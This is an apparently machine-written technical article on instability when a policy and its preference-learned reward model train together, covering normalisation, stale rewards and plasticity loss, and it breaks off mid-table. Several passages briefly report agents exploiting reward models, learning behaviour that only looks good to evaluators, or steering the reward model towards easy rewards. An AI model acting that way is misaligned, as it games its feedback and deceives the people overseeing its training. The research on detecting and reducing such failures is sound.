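# Instability when a policy and its learned reward model are trained together from preferences

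## How a policy and a reward model are trained together

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, without a hand-written formula for good behaviour. An evaluator, often a person, watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learns to score behaviour consistently with those choices, and the agent trains to maximise its total score. In the online form of the method, the agent and the reward model both learn during the same run. The agent trains on the current reward model's scores, and the next version of the model learns from the evaluator's choices between clips of the agent's recent behaviour.

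The method exists because reward formulas are hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where a simple function of the robot's sensor readings will often reward something that nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two independent papers from 2011. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" is a newer name that at first meant the same method, and now covers other kinds of feedback as well as comparisons.

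A drawback of training the policy and reward model together is that neither has a fixed target, because progress in one changes the problem the other has to solve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed while the policy learns.

### Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward

An agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state (a robot's joint angles and speeds, or the last few frames of a video game), takes an action (a set of motor torques, or a joystick move), and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions. It is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

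$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example of discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 counts for $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching the goal sooner. It also keeps the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards, finite when a task never ends. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

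Many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy, called the critic or Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The critic's training target is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times its own estimate of the next state's value. If the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the next state's estimated value is 10, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$, and an update moves $Q(s,a)$ some way towards it. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. Rewards spread backwards through the critic, so a wrong reward in one state affects the values of all the states that lead there.

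Algorithms also differ in which experience they use. On-policy algorithms, such as trust region policy optimization (TRPO), advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only from experience the current policy has just collected, then discard it. Off-policy algorithms, such as deep Q-networks (DQN) and soft actor-critic (SAC), store past transitions in a replay buffer and keep learning from samples of them, including transitions that much older policies produced. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training uses data more efficiently. Each entry in the buffer holds a state, an action, the next state and the reward as a number, which stays correct only as long as the reward function doesn't change.

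### The 2017 loop

Christiano and colleagues removed the environment's reward and put a learned one, $\hat r(o,a)$, in its place, where $o$ is an observation and $a$ an action. Three processes keep the system going:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. A selection routine picks pairs of segments from that behaviour and sends each pair to the evaluator as a query.
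3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously. Behaviour goes from the policy to the evaluator, answers go from the evaluator to the reward model, and new parameters go from the reward model back to the policy. The policy may therefore be training on a reward model that has not yet been trained on the latest answers, and the evaluator may be judging clips from an earlier version of the policy.

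The clips last 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games. The evaluator can prefer either clip, call a tie, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair is left out of the data.

The policy needs a reward model before it can learn, and the reward model needs behaviour to compare. The appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports that a quarter of the robotics comparisons, and 500 of the Atari ones, came from a policy with random initial weights. In Atari, the researchers also trained the reward model for 200 passes over these comparisons before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn something bad from an untrained predictor. They then asked for comparisons less often as training went on. In robotics, the rate after $T$ frames was $2{,}000{,}000/(T + 2{,}000{,}000)$ of its starting value,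 which is half at two million frames and a quarter at six million. The Atari reward model was trained on only the last 3,000 answers, so that old comparisons would not outweigh new ones as the policy changed.

### From comparisons to a reward function

The evaluator gives no numbers, only choices, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. It is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. For segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ it sets the probability that the evaluator prefers the first at

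$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If the predicted rewards add up to 3.0 over one segment and 2.0 over the other, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) = 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4) = 0.73$. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73.

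Training then picks the reward model whose probabilities fit the recorded answers best, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]$$

where the sum and its minus sign cover both terms, and $\mu$ records the answer: $(1,0)$ if the evaluator preferred the first segment, $(0,1)$ for the second, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. In the example, an answer in favour of the first segment costs $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. The opposite answer costs $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and it pushes the two totals much harder towards changing places.

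The loss does not fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability when the segments are equally long, so the comparisons cannot fix the zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to zero mean and constant spread before the policy used them. A single comparison depends only on each segment's total reward, so it takes many overlapping comparisons to learn which moment earned the preference. Behaviour that never appears in a compared segment has no term in the loss, so its reward is whatever the network extrapolates. Kaufmann and colleagues point to a related mismatch. The reward model is fitted to predict comparisons, but the policy is trained to maximise its output, which can lead to a poor policy even when the fit looks good.

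Evaluators also make mistakes, sometimes on easy pairs. If two totals differ by 10 and the evaluator presses the wrong key, the loss for that answer is about 10 under the plain formula. The 2017 method therefore assumes a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5%, so the loss from the same mistake is about 3.

Christiano and colleagues fitted an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. They also used the ensemble to choose queries. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed from recent behaviour, had each model predict the preferred segment, and kept the pairs where the predictions varied most. A pair is a good candidate if three models put the chance that the first segment wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If they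 give 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75, the answer would probably add little information. They call this method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### The off-policy version

Because the predicted reward keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, A2C for Atari and TRPO for robotics, which need a lot of new experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses SAC, an off-policy algorithm, with a replay buffer, and recomputes the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. Before requesting any preferences, the agent also explores for 10,000 steps, with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already seen, so that the first clips show more varied behavior than random movement.

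In locomotion tests, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, with a limit of 1,400 comparisons. An on-policy version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 comparisons, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods differ in pre-training, learning algorithm and choice of queries, so these results don't show how much each difference matters, though adding pre-training to the on-policy version improved its performance on two of the three tasks.

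*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) compares the two designs and classifies PEBBLE as "offline" learning. The label can mislead because "offline" more often means learning from a fixed dataset, while a PEBBLE agent keeps acting and asking for preferences throughout training.

Most later work starts from one of these two loops, and the newest variants mainly replace the person who gives preferences with a model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) includes versions in which a vision-language model compares two images of a robot arm at work, while the reward model still trains on the Bradley-Terry loss. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) uses a language model as the evaluator and DQN as the learner.

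### Scripted evaluators and test tasks

To tell whether joint training has failed, an experimenter needs a measure of success that does not depend on the reward model. Experimenters usually get one by generating the preferences with a scripted evaluator, a program that sums the task's true reward over each of the two segments being compared and marks the one with the higher total as preferred. The agent has no access to the true reward, but the experimenter can plot the true return beside the predicted return.

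People make mistakes, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, defines six scripted evaluators, one of which is perfect. Another answers at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to true rewards, so it errs mostly on close calls. It picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the true totals are 3 and 2, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. A third gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1, whatever the gap. Of the other three, one skips pairs in which neither segment is any good, one declares ties when the totals are close, and one gives more weight to the end of a segment than to its beginning.

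Experiments often use four families of tasks. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and the 2017 experiments used it for eight robotics tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole. The Atari tasks are old video games, and the same paper included seven of them. The DeepMind Control Suite has other simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a four-legged "quadruped". Meta-World has a simulated robot arm that opens doors, presses buttons and sweeps objects into a hole. Researchers usually report the arm's success rate instead of its return.

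Such environments can reveal the goal. For example, if an episode ends when the robot falls over, the agent can infer that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues hid these endings from the agent and blanked out the score on the Atari screen. Otherwise, an agent could appear to learn from preferences when it was actually learning the task from these cues.

The 2017 method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons. On Atari, it used 5,500 comparisons and did less well. It came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 scripted answers, but never did on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human answers, the agent failed to get past the first level of Q*bert. Evaluators took three to five seconds per query, and the human experiments took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

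All this feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step segments come to 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of a 50-million-step run. For the rest of the interactions, the policy trained only on the reward model's predictions. In robotics, the average result was comparable to training on the true reward, but training with learned rewards was less stable and varied more from run to run.

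### Co-adaptation instability

After $k$ rounds of the loop, the policy is $\pi_k$ and the reward model is $\hat r_k$. The policy trains to maximise its expected return under $\hat r_k$, so replacing $\hat r_k$ with $\hat r_{k+1}$ changes which policy is best. The new reward model $\hat r_{k+1}$ learns from comparisons of segments that $\pi_k$ and earlier policies produced, so changing the policy changes what the reward model can learn. Co-adaptation instability is a descriptive name for the training failures that arise through these two effects.

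*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the reward model shapes the policy, how the policy shapes the feedback data, and how these effects can reinforce each other. Behaviour with an overestimated reward becomes more common in the feedback data, and behaviour with an underestimated reward disappears from it. Feedback can hardly correct the mistake once the policy stops producing alternatives.

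In an invented example, a robot can walk or hop. Walking earns a true reward of 1.0 per step and hopping earns 0.6, but an early reward model predicts 0.3 for walking and 0.8 for hopping. At first the policy uses each gait half the time. If the selection routine draws segments at random, about 50 of every 100 queries compare a walk with a hop, and the answer to each is evidence against the reward model's error. Because the policy trains on the predicted rewards, it drifts towards hopping. When 90% of segments are hops, 18 queries in 100 compare the two gaits. At 99%, about 2 do. Although the evaluator answers every query correctly, nearly all of them now compare two hops.

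Whether this run fails depends on when the mixed comparisons reach the reward model. If enough of them arrive early, the reward model swaps the two numbers and the robot learns to walk. Training the two together can correct errors as well as entrench them, because a policy that moves into overrated behaviour also shows that behaviour to the evaluator. Freezing the reward model before policy training does not easily solve the problem, because, as the *Open Problems* survey notes, a reward model trained only on previously collected data is likely to generalise badly to what the policy does later. *Open Problems* also describes a trade-off in the interval between batches of new comparisons. If the interval is too short, the policy makes little use of the information in each batch, and if it is too long, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

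Plain label noise is a different problem, because a noisy evaluator would give wrong answers even if the policy never changed. In the *B-Pref* tests, Lee and colleagues found that both PEBBLE and the on-policy method often performed poorly with the two evaluators that give wrong answers. Label noise matters in practice, but running the same loop with a perfect scripted evaluator removes it, so any problems that remain have another cause. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) addresses an extreme kind of noise, human experts who systematically give reversed answers. It simulates these experts inside the PEBBLE loop and learns how much to trust each one.

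This problem also differs from a badly written fixed reward. Lee and colleagues, in the PEBBLE paper, trained the two-legged walker on the Control Suite's own hand-written reward, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, they got it to use both legs. The hand-written formula was flawed before training began, and no choice of data or timing would change that. In the gait example, the evaluator's standard is sound, but the current estimate of it is wrong, and that error depends on the history of the run. Tests with scripted evaluators cannot detect a flaw like the one in the walker's reward because they treat the task reward as correct by definition, so a one-legged walk with the maximum score would count as a success.

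These failures arise at different points in the training loop. With a nonstationary reward, the same action gets different scores at different times, so the training target for the policy and its critic keeps changing. Stale rewards are scores from earlier versions of the reward model that remain in the replay buffer and are still used to train the critic. Query-policy misalignment means asking the evaluator about behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. In reward model exploitation, the policy finds behaviour that the model overrates, usually behaviour that no comparison has covered, and predicted return rises while true return stalls or falls. Sometimes the evaluator misjudges what a clip shows, and the policy learns behaviour that only looks good in the clip. If the policy's training accounts for its effect on future comparisons, the policy may gain by steering the reward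 model towards rewards that are easy to earn.

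## A reward that changes while the policy is learning

A nonstationary reward scores the same action differently at different times in training. When the policy and reward model are trained together, the scores can change each time the reward model is refit, and the policy then continues from behaviour it learned under the old scores. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a preference-learned reward as a changing signal when comparisons arrive in rounds, when the reward model is refit as the policy's behaviour changes, or when the policy and the evaluator change together. Ordinary online training therefore has a changing reward even if the evaluator's standard stays the same.

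Suppose refitting the reward model raises one action's score from 0.3 to 0.7. The old score may have been too low, and the refit corrected it because the evaluator kept preferring clips that contained the action. The new model may instead score everything 0.4 higher, because comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward. That shift gives the policy nothing to learn. The change may also be noise, because many different reward functions can fit a few dozen comparisons. A network trained on so few might have scored the action 0.2 from another random initialisation.

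The policy's learning algorithm receives only the new reward value, so it cannot distinguish a correction from an arbitrary shift or noise. A remedy for one case can also do harm in another. Rescaling the reward model's output removes arbitrary shifts but not noise, and slowing the model's updates also delays corrections.

### Shifts of level and scale

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves comparisons of equal-length segments unchanged, but it moves the values that a critic has to learn. In a task that never ends,

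$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = Q(s,a) + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 0.1$, every value rises by 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and by 20 when $\gamma = 0.995$, the setting in the 2017 robotics experiments. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) states the same rule and adds that values measured relative to the average reward do not change.

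Since every value rises by the same amount, the best policy stays the same. But the critic takes time to learn the new values, and until it does, it can rank actions wrongly. Its training targets contain its own old estimates, so the first update after the shift adds only 0.1 of the missing 10. If a critic keeps its values in a table and updates every entry once per sweep, the gap shrinks by 1% a sweep, so half of it remains after 69 sweeps and a tenth after 229. In practice the updates are also uneven. Suppose that before the shift the policy's usual action is worth 100 and a rarely tried alternative is worth 101. Partway through learning the new values, the critic might have raised the usual action by 4 and the alternative by 2, so it rates the worse action at 104 and the better one at 103. A downward shift temporarily favors rarely tried actions instead.

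Scale is slightly different because it affects how well the reward model fits the comparisons. Doubling all rewards turns totals of 3 and 2 into 6 and 4, and raises the predicted probability that the first segment wins from 0.73 to 0.88. A perfect scripted evaluator always prefers the segment with the higher true total, so once the reward model orders the compared segments correctly, larger rewards fit the answers better, and in this example the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13. The scale can then keep growing until regularisation or the end of fitting stops it. The critic's values all grow in proportion, although the evaluator's preferences have not changed.

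### Shifts when episodes end

If the agent's behaviour decides how long an episode lasts, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. For example, without discounting, a route that earns a total of 3 over 10 steps is better than one that earns 2 over 5 steps. After a shift of −0.5 per step, the totals are −2 and −0.5, so the shorter route is better. An upward shift favours long episodes, and a large enough one makes it worthwhile never to finish.

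Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, describe a case where the reversal affects safety. An agent in a small grid world has to get past a box to reach a goal. Pushing the box into a corner is quick but irreversible. A reward model gives +1 for the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 otherwise, so the quick route totals 0 and the careful route totals 1. If 1 is subtracted from the reward at every step, the totals become −5 and −6. Pushing the box into the corner now earns more reward, and no comparison of equal-length clips could have revealed the change. Frye and Feige point out that fixing the average reward removes the ambiguity, but the right average would have to be found by experiment in each new task, and the experiments could be unsafe. They avoid the problem by training the policy directly on the preferences, without a reward model.

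Christiano and colleagues hid episode endings from the agent in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which also protects against reversals. If all episodes are equally long or never end, a constant shift in the reward adds the same amount to every policy's return. However, the agent must then learn from the reward model how bad an ending is. In the Atari game Seaquest, a later agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, because the penalty for losing the game was smaller than what it gained by staying underwater and shooting for longer.

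### Normalisation

The usual fix for arbitrary shifts is to rescale the reward model's output after training. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did this every 100,000 agent steps, setting the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over all the clips the evaluator had compared so far. The reward model stayed fixed during each round of 100,000 steps, and a run of 50 million steps had 500 rounds.

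Suppose one version of a reward model scores three behaviours at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the next version scores them at 5.4, 5.8 and 6.2. The second set is the first one doubled, plus 5. After normalisation, both sets become −0.061, 0 and 0.061, so the change does not affect the policy.

Ibarz and colleagues found a reward standard deviation of 0.05 by trial, and report that it mattered for stability because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, behaviour that stays one standard deviation above average is worth $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$. Ibarz and colleagues also tried to make the agent less sensitive to scale by using algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, but could not get these to train stably. Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.05 in Atari and 1 in robotics. They normalised each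 member of the ensemble before averaging, since a member with ten times the spread of the others would otherwise dominate the average.

Normalisation can change a behaviour's reward even when the reward model does not change, because the mean and spread depend on which clips are in the data, and the clips change as the policy improves. If clips scored at 0.8 and 1.0 join the three above, the mean rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the normalised reward for the behaviour with a raw score of 0.6 drops from 0.061 to 0. For a policy that keeps repeating this behaviour at $\gamma = 0.99$, the value falls by about 6. So normalisation replaces a large and unpredictable drift with a smaller one that follows the policy's progress. It fixes only the mean and spread, so if a refit swaps the order of two behaviours, they stay swapped after normalisation, as they should if the refit was a correction.

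The learning algorithm can also adjust for reward offsets. *Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, so that the critic only has to learn how states differ from one another. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested five common algorithms, including SAC, PPO and DQN, on tasks without episode boundaries. All five did poorly when the rewards shared a constant offset, and centering removed this sensitivity. The average reward is harder to estimate for off-policy algorithms, because their replay buffers also contain rewards collected by older policies. A plain moving average still helped these algorithms in the study, though less than an estimate based on the critic's errors. The offsets in these experiments were a constant part of the task. An offset that jumps each time the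 reward model is refitted is harder to handle, because the running estimate has to catch up after each jump.

### Policy gradients and value-based agents

Christiano and colleagues chose A2C and TRPO because the reward changes during training. Both are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly by making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Researchers had already used such methods successfully with a changing learned reward in imitation learning.

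On-policy algorithms should be somewhat robust to a changing reward, because they learn only from experience that the reward model has just scored. But they usually also have a critic that predicts future reward, and its predictions can lag behind the reward model. In the 2017 experiments, A2C added up five steps of predicted reward before relying on the critic. After the reward shifts by 0.1 a step, the five-step targets immediately include 0.49 of the 10 missing from the critic's estimate, against 0.1 for a one-step target. This makes the lag about five times shorter but doesn't remove it. PPO, which is also on-policy, was among the algorithms that did poorly with constant reward offsets in the tests by Wan and colleagues.

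Christiano and colleagues kept every setting at its standard value except TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and relies on this limit (the "trust region") to keep the agent exploring for long enough. This is reasonable when the reward is fixed, because the policy becomes less random slowly and the agent tries the alternatives along the way. If the reward changes after the policy has become less random, nothing makes it more random again, and the agent may never try the action that the new reward model favours.

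The bonus had a weight of 0.01 in most of the robotics tasks. In a single choice between two actions whose predicted values differ by $\Delta$, a bonus with weight $\beta$ makes it optimal to pick the higher-valued action $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.01$, the agent should take the higher-valued action 88% of the time if $\Delta = 0.02$, and the other action about once in 22,000 tries if $\Delta = 0.1$. The predicted rewards had a standard deviation of 1, so a bonus of this size mainly keeps the agent trying both actions when their predicted values are nearly equal. It does little to make the agent try an action that the current reward model badly underrates.

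Christiano and colleagues did not quantify the extra variance they saw with learned rewards. The robotics curves average five runs, except those with human answers, which show a single run. With 1,400 scripted answers, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. They name the entropy bonus and small changes in reward scale as possible reasons. They did not run a value-based agent for comparison, so their case for policy gradients is a sensible design argument that they did not test.

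In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an extended DQN, a value-based agent, on rewards learned from scripted preferences and compared its scores with those from 2017. They call the 2017 agent A3C, the algorithm of which A2C is a synchronous version.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 answers | DQN, 3,400 answers | A3C, 5,500 answers | A3C, 3,300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
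| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither agent performs better overall. The gap in Enduro has little to do with preferences, since A3C struggles there even with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that reward learning works about equally well with two very different kinds of algorithm. However, they found that training became unstable when the policy and the reward model shared weights, or when they copied weights from the policy into the reward model. They had hoped this would save effort, since both networks must learn to interpret the same screen.

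Results in robotics are similarly mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested the off-policy PEBBLE and PrefPPO, an on-policy version of the 2017 method. It measured each method's true return as a fraction of the return of an agent training on the true reward, averaged over the whole run. With 500 answers from a perfect evaluator, PEBBLE reached 0.86 on a running task ("cheetah-run") and PrefPPO reached 0.62. With 50 answers, PrefPPO reached 0.50 and PEBBLE 0.35. PrefPPO was ahead on the four-legged walker with either number of answers, and far behind on the robot-arm tasks. A high fraction can also mean that the comparison agent was weak, so these figures are not a direct ranking of the algorithms.

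These examples show that a changing reward does not rule out value-based learning. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* even starts its DQN agent on an arbitrary stand-in reward to collect behaviour for the first comparisons, then switches to the learned reward. All these value-based systems recompute old rewards with the current model, because otherwise they would also be learning from stale rewards.

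### Critics that lose the ability to adapt

A critic can only follow a changing reward if it can still learn. Researchers call a gradual decline in a network's ability to fit new data "loss of plasticity", though the loss need not be permanent. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict test, under which a network has lost plasticity if it now fits its objective less well than a freshly initialised network would.

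Their experiments point to two causes that could easily arise with a reward learned from preferences. One is a large average target. They trained networks to output random numbers for images of handwritten digits, with a constant added to every number, and then gave them new random numbers to learn. The larger the constant, the worse the networks did on the new task, even when the new targets were centred on zero. The other is sudden change in the targets. They trained a network to memorise random labels for photographs and replaced some of the labels at intervals. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm. Replacing 10% at a time made the decline much faster, and replacing all of them at once was worse still, although the total number of replacements was the same.

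A reward shift of 0.1 per step is small, but it becomes an offset of 10 in the critic's targets, and refitting the reward model changes all the targets at once. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes why offsets may do damage. Networks tend to store an offset in their weights instead of in the bias term meant for it. Critics also usually train on squared errors, so an error of 10 produces a gradient ten times as large as an error of 1, which can make the weights grow quickly. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that in SAC, the algorithm PEBBLE uses, the critic's plasticity matters more than the policy's.

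On-policy agents can lose plasticity too. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found this in PPO. The extent of the loss depended significantly on the policy's standard deviation, which measures how widely the agent varies its actions. An entropy bonus affects this standard deviation, so it may change how well the networks keep learning as well as how much the agent explores.

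The causes are still in dispute. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats each change of objective as a new task that starts from where the last one ended, and uses this to derive a remedy called Sample Weight Decay. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown, and sorts existing remedies into those that constrain or perturb the weights and those that periodically reset some or all of the network. Lyle and colleagues got good results in Atari and other settings by combining layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network in a fixed range, with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. None of these experiments used a reward learned from preferences, so the link to joint training is plausible but only inferred from how critics respond to offsets and sudden changes in general.

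### Noise from an immature reward model

Normalisation does not fix a reward model that is inaccurate because it has had little training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed analysis of this problem in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents whose reward comes from a network that learns alongside the policy, a class that includes preference-based learning. In their own tasks, which do not use preferences, a network called the discriminator predicts a label from the agent's observations, and the agent earns more if the discriminator gives the correct label a high probability.

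In one task, the agent sees a cluttered picture only through a small window, which it moves 18 times before the discriminator has to name the digit in the picture. Early in training, the discriminator cannot read digits yet, so a well-placed window earns no more reward than a badly placed one. The agent therefore doesn't learn to look at the digit, and the discriminator keeps training on patches of background. The discriminator's noisy rewards slow the policy's learning, and the uninformative observations that result slow the discriminator's learning in turn.

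To analyse the noise, they imagine an ideal discriminator that gives the correct label $y$ the probability $p$ that the observations really support. The actual discriminator gives $q = p + \delta$, where $\delta$ is its error. The reward is $g(q) - g(p(y))$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of the label before the agent has seen anything, and $g$ is some increasing function. The noise in the reward is then $\varepsilon = g(q) - g(p)$, and for small errors its mean and variance are roughly

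$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] \approx g'(p)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g''(p)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$$

$$\mathbb{V}[\varepsilon] \approx g'(p)^2\,\mathbb{V}[\delta] + \tfrac{1}{4}\, g''(p)^2\,\mathbb{V}[\delta^2] + g'(p)\,g''(p)\,\mathrm{Cov}[\delta,\delta^2]$$

Earlier work mostly used the logarithm for $g$, for information-theoretic reasons. Its slope is $1/p$, so it magnifies errors when $p$ is small. If $p$ is 0.2 and the discriminator is off by 0.1 in either direction with equal chance, the logarithmic reward is off by −0.69 or +0.41. The reward is too low by 0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.55. At $p = 0.8$, the same errors give a standard deviation of only 0.13. The noise is therefore worst early in training, when $p$ is small because the agent has seen little that would identify the label.

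Li and colleagues replace the logarithm with a straight line, $q - p(y)$. The noise in the reward is then just $\delta$, whatever the value of $p$, and if the errors average zero, so does the noise. They also set negative rewards to zero, which gives the clipped linear reward

$$\bar r = \max\big(q - p(y),\, 0\big)$$

The argument for clipping is that observations should not normally make the correct label less likely than it was at the start, so a lower $q$ is probably the discriminator's mistake. Clipping brings back some bias but reduces the noise. If $p$ and $p(y)$ are both 0.1 and the error is ±0.05, the clipped reward is 0.05 or 0, which averages 0.025 instead of the correct 0, but its spread is half that of the unclipped reward.

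The assumption that errors average zero has some support from the digit task. A discriminator in training was compared with one from a finished run, on 1,000 test samples at each of four stages. The differences centred near zero and were nearly symmetric, except at the very beginning. The other tasks were assumed to behave the same way.

The experiments covered three tasks, with three runs per experiment. On digit recognition, with two different models, the clipped linear reward learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy. In the second task, a simulated robot walks around a table to count partly hidden objects, and the clipped linear reward again did best. In the third, an agent in a four-room grid receives one of 128 labels at random and must end up where the discriminator can guess the label. Twenty steps allow at most 103 distinguishable "skills". The logarithm should do worst on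 this task, since $p$ can be close to 1/128, and the improvement was largest here. The clipped linear reward nearly equalled DISDAIN, a method designed for this problem that trains several discriminators and rewards the agent for visiting places where they disagree. Clipping accounted for a good part of the improvement, adding about 23 skills to the linear reward on this task, though it added only 1 to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on digits.

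Low noise in the reward is not enough for the agent to learn well. Another reward function tested, $g(x) = x^6$, has little bias and variance, but it turns every probability below 0.5 into a number below 0.016. The agent could hardly tell a useless observation from a fairly good one, and learned poorly.

To find out how much the noise mattered, Li and colleagues replaced the live discriminator with a fixed one from a run that had already converged, and trained a new policy on the digit task. They call this test "reward hacking", but not in the usual sense of an agent exploiting flaws in its reward. With the fixed discriminator, the policy learned faster and reached higher accuracy, and the logarithmic, linear and accuracy-based rewards all did about equally well. With a live discriminator, performance dropped much less for the clipped linear reward than for the other two. This fits the explanation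 that its advantage comes from handling noise.

However, the converged discriminator is more accurate than a new one and also stays fixed throughout training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain comes from each difference. Freezing a half-trained discriminator would help to separate the two effects.

The result may not carry over to preferences. The discriminator is given the correct label for every attempt, while an evaluator compares under 1% of the agent's behaviour, so a preference model's errors may not average out in the same way. The clipping also relies on a known floor, $p(y)$, but a preference-based reward has no level below which a score must be wrong. Li and colleagues leave language-model training from human feedback, and reward models that output an unconstrained number instead of a class probability, to future work. Their remedy directly addresses only the noisy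 rewards, not the uninformative observations.

### How far predictions move between refits

Metcalf and colleagues measured the instability in an actual preference-based loop. PEBBLE trains the reward model only on segments that the evaluator has compared. Their method, REED, adds a second task that needs no evaluator, in which the network predicts an internal representation of the next state from a state and an action. Before each round of queries, REED trains the network on this task using every transition in the replay buffer. A single linear layer on top of the same internal features then learns the preferences. Even with only 50 answers from the evaluator, the features are therefore trained on everything the agent has done.

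They expected this to steady the reward, and tested it on the two-legged and four-legged walkers. After every refit, they recorded the predicted reward for each transition in the buffer, then computed the variance of those predictions, over ten random seeds. With few answers, REED's predictions varied less than PEBBLE's. With 500 or more answers, the variance was similar for both methods, and their returns were also closer together.

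The returns below use the same fraction as before, with a perfect evaluator. REED has two versions, which score the next-state prediction differently.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
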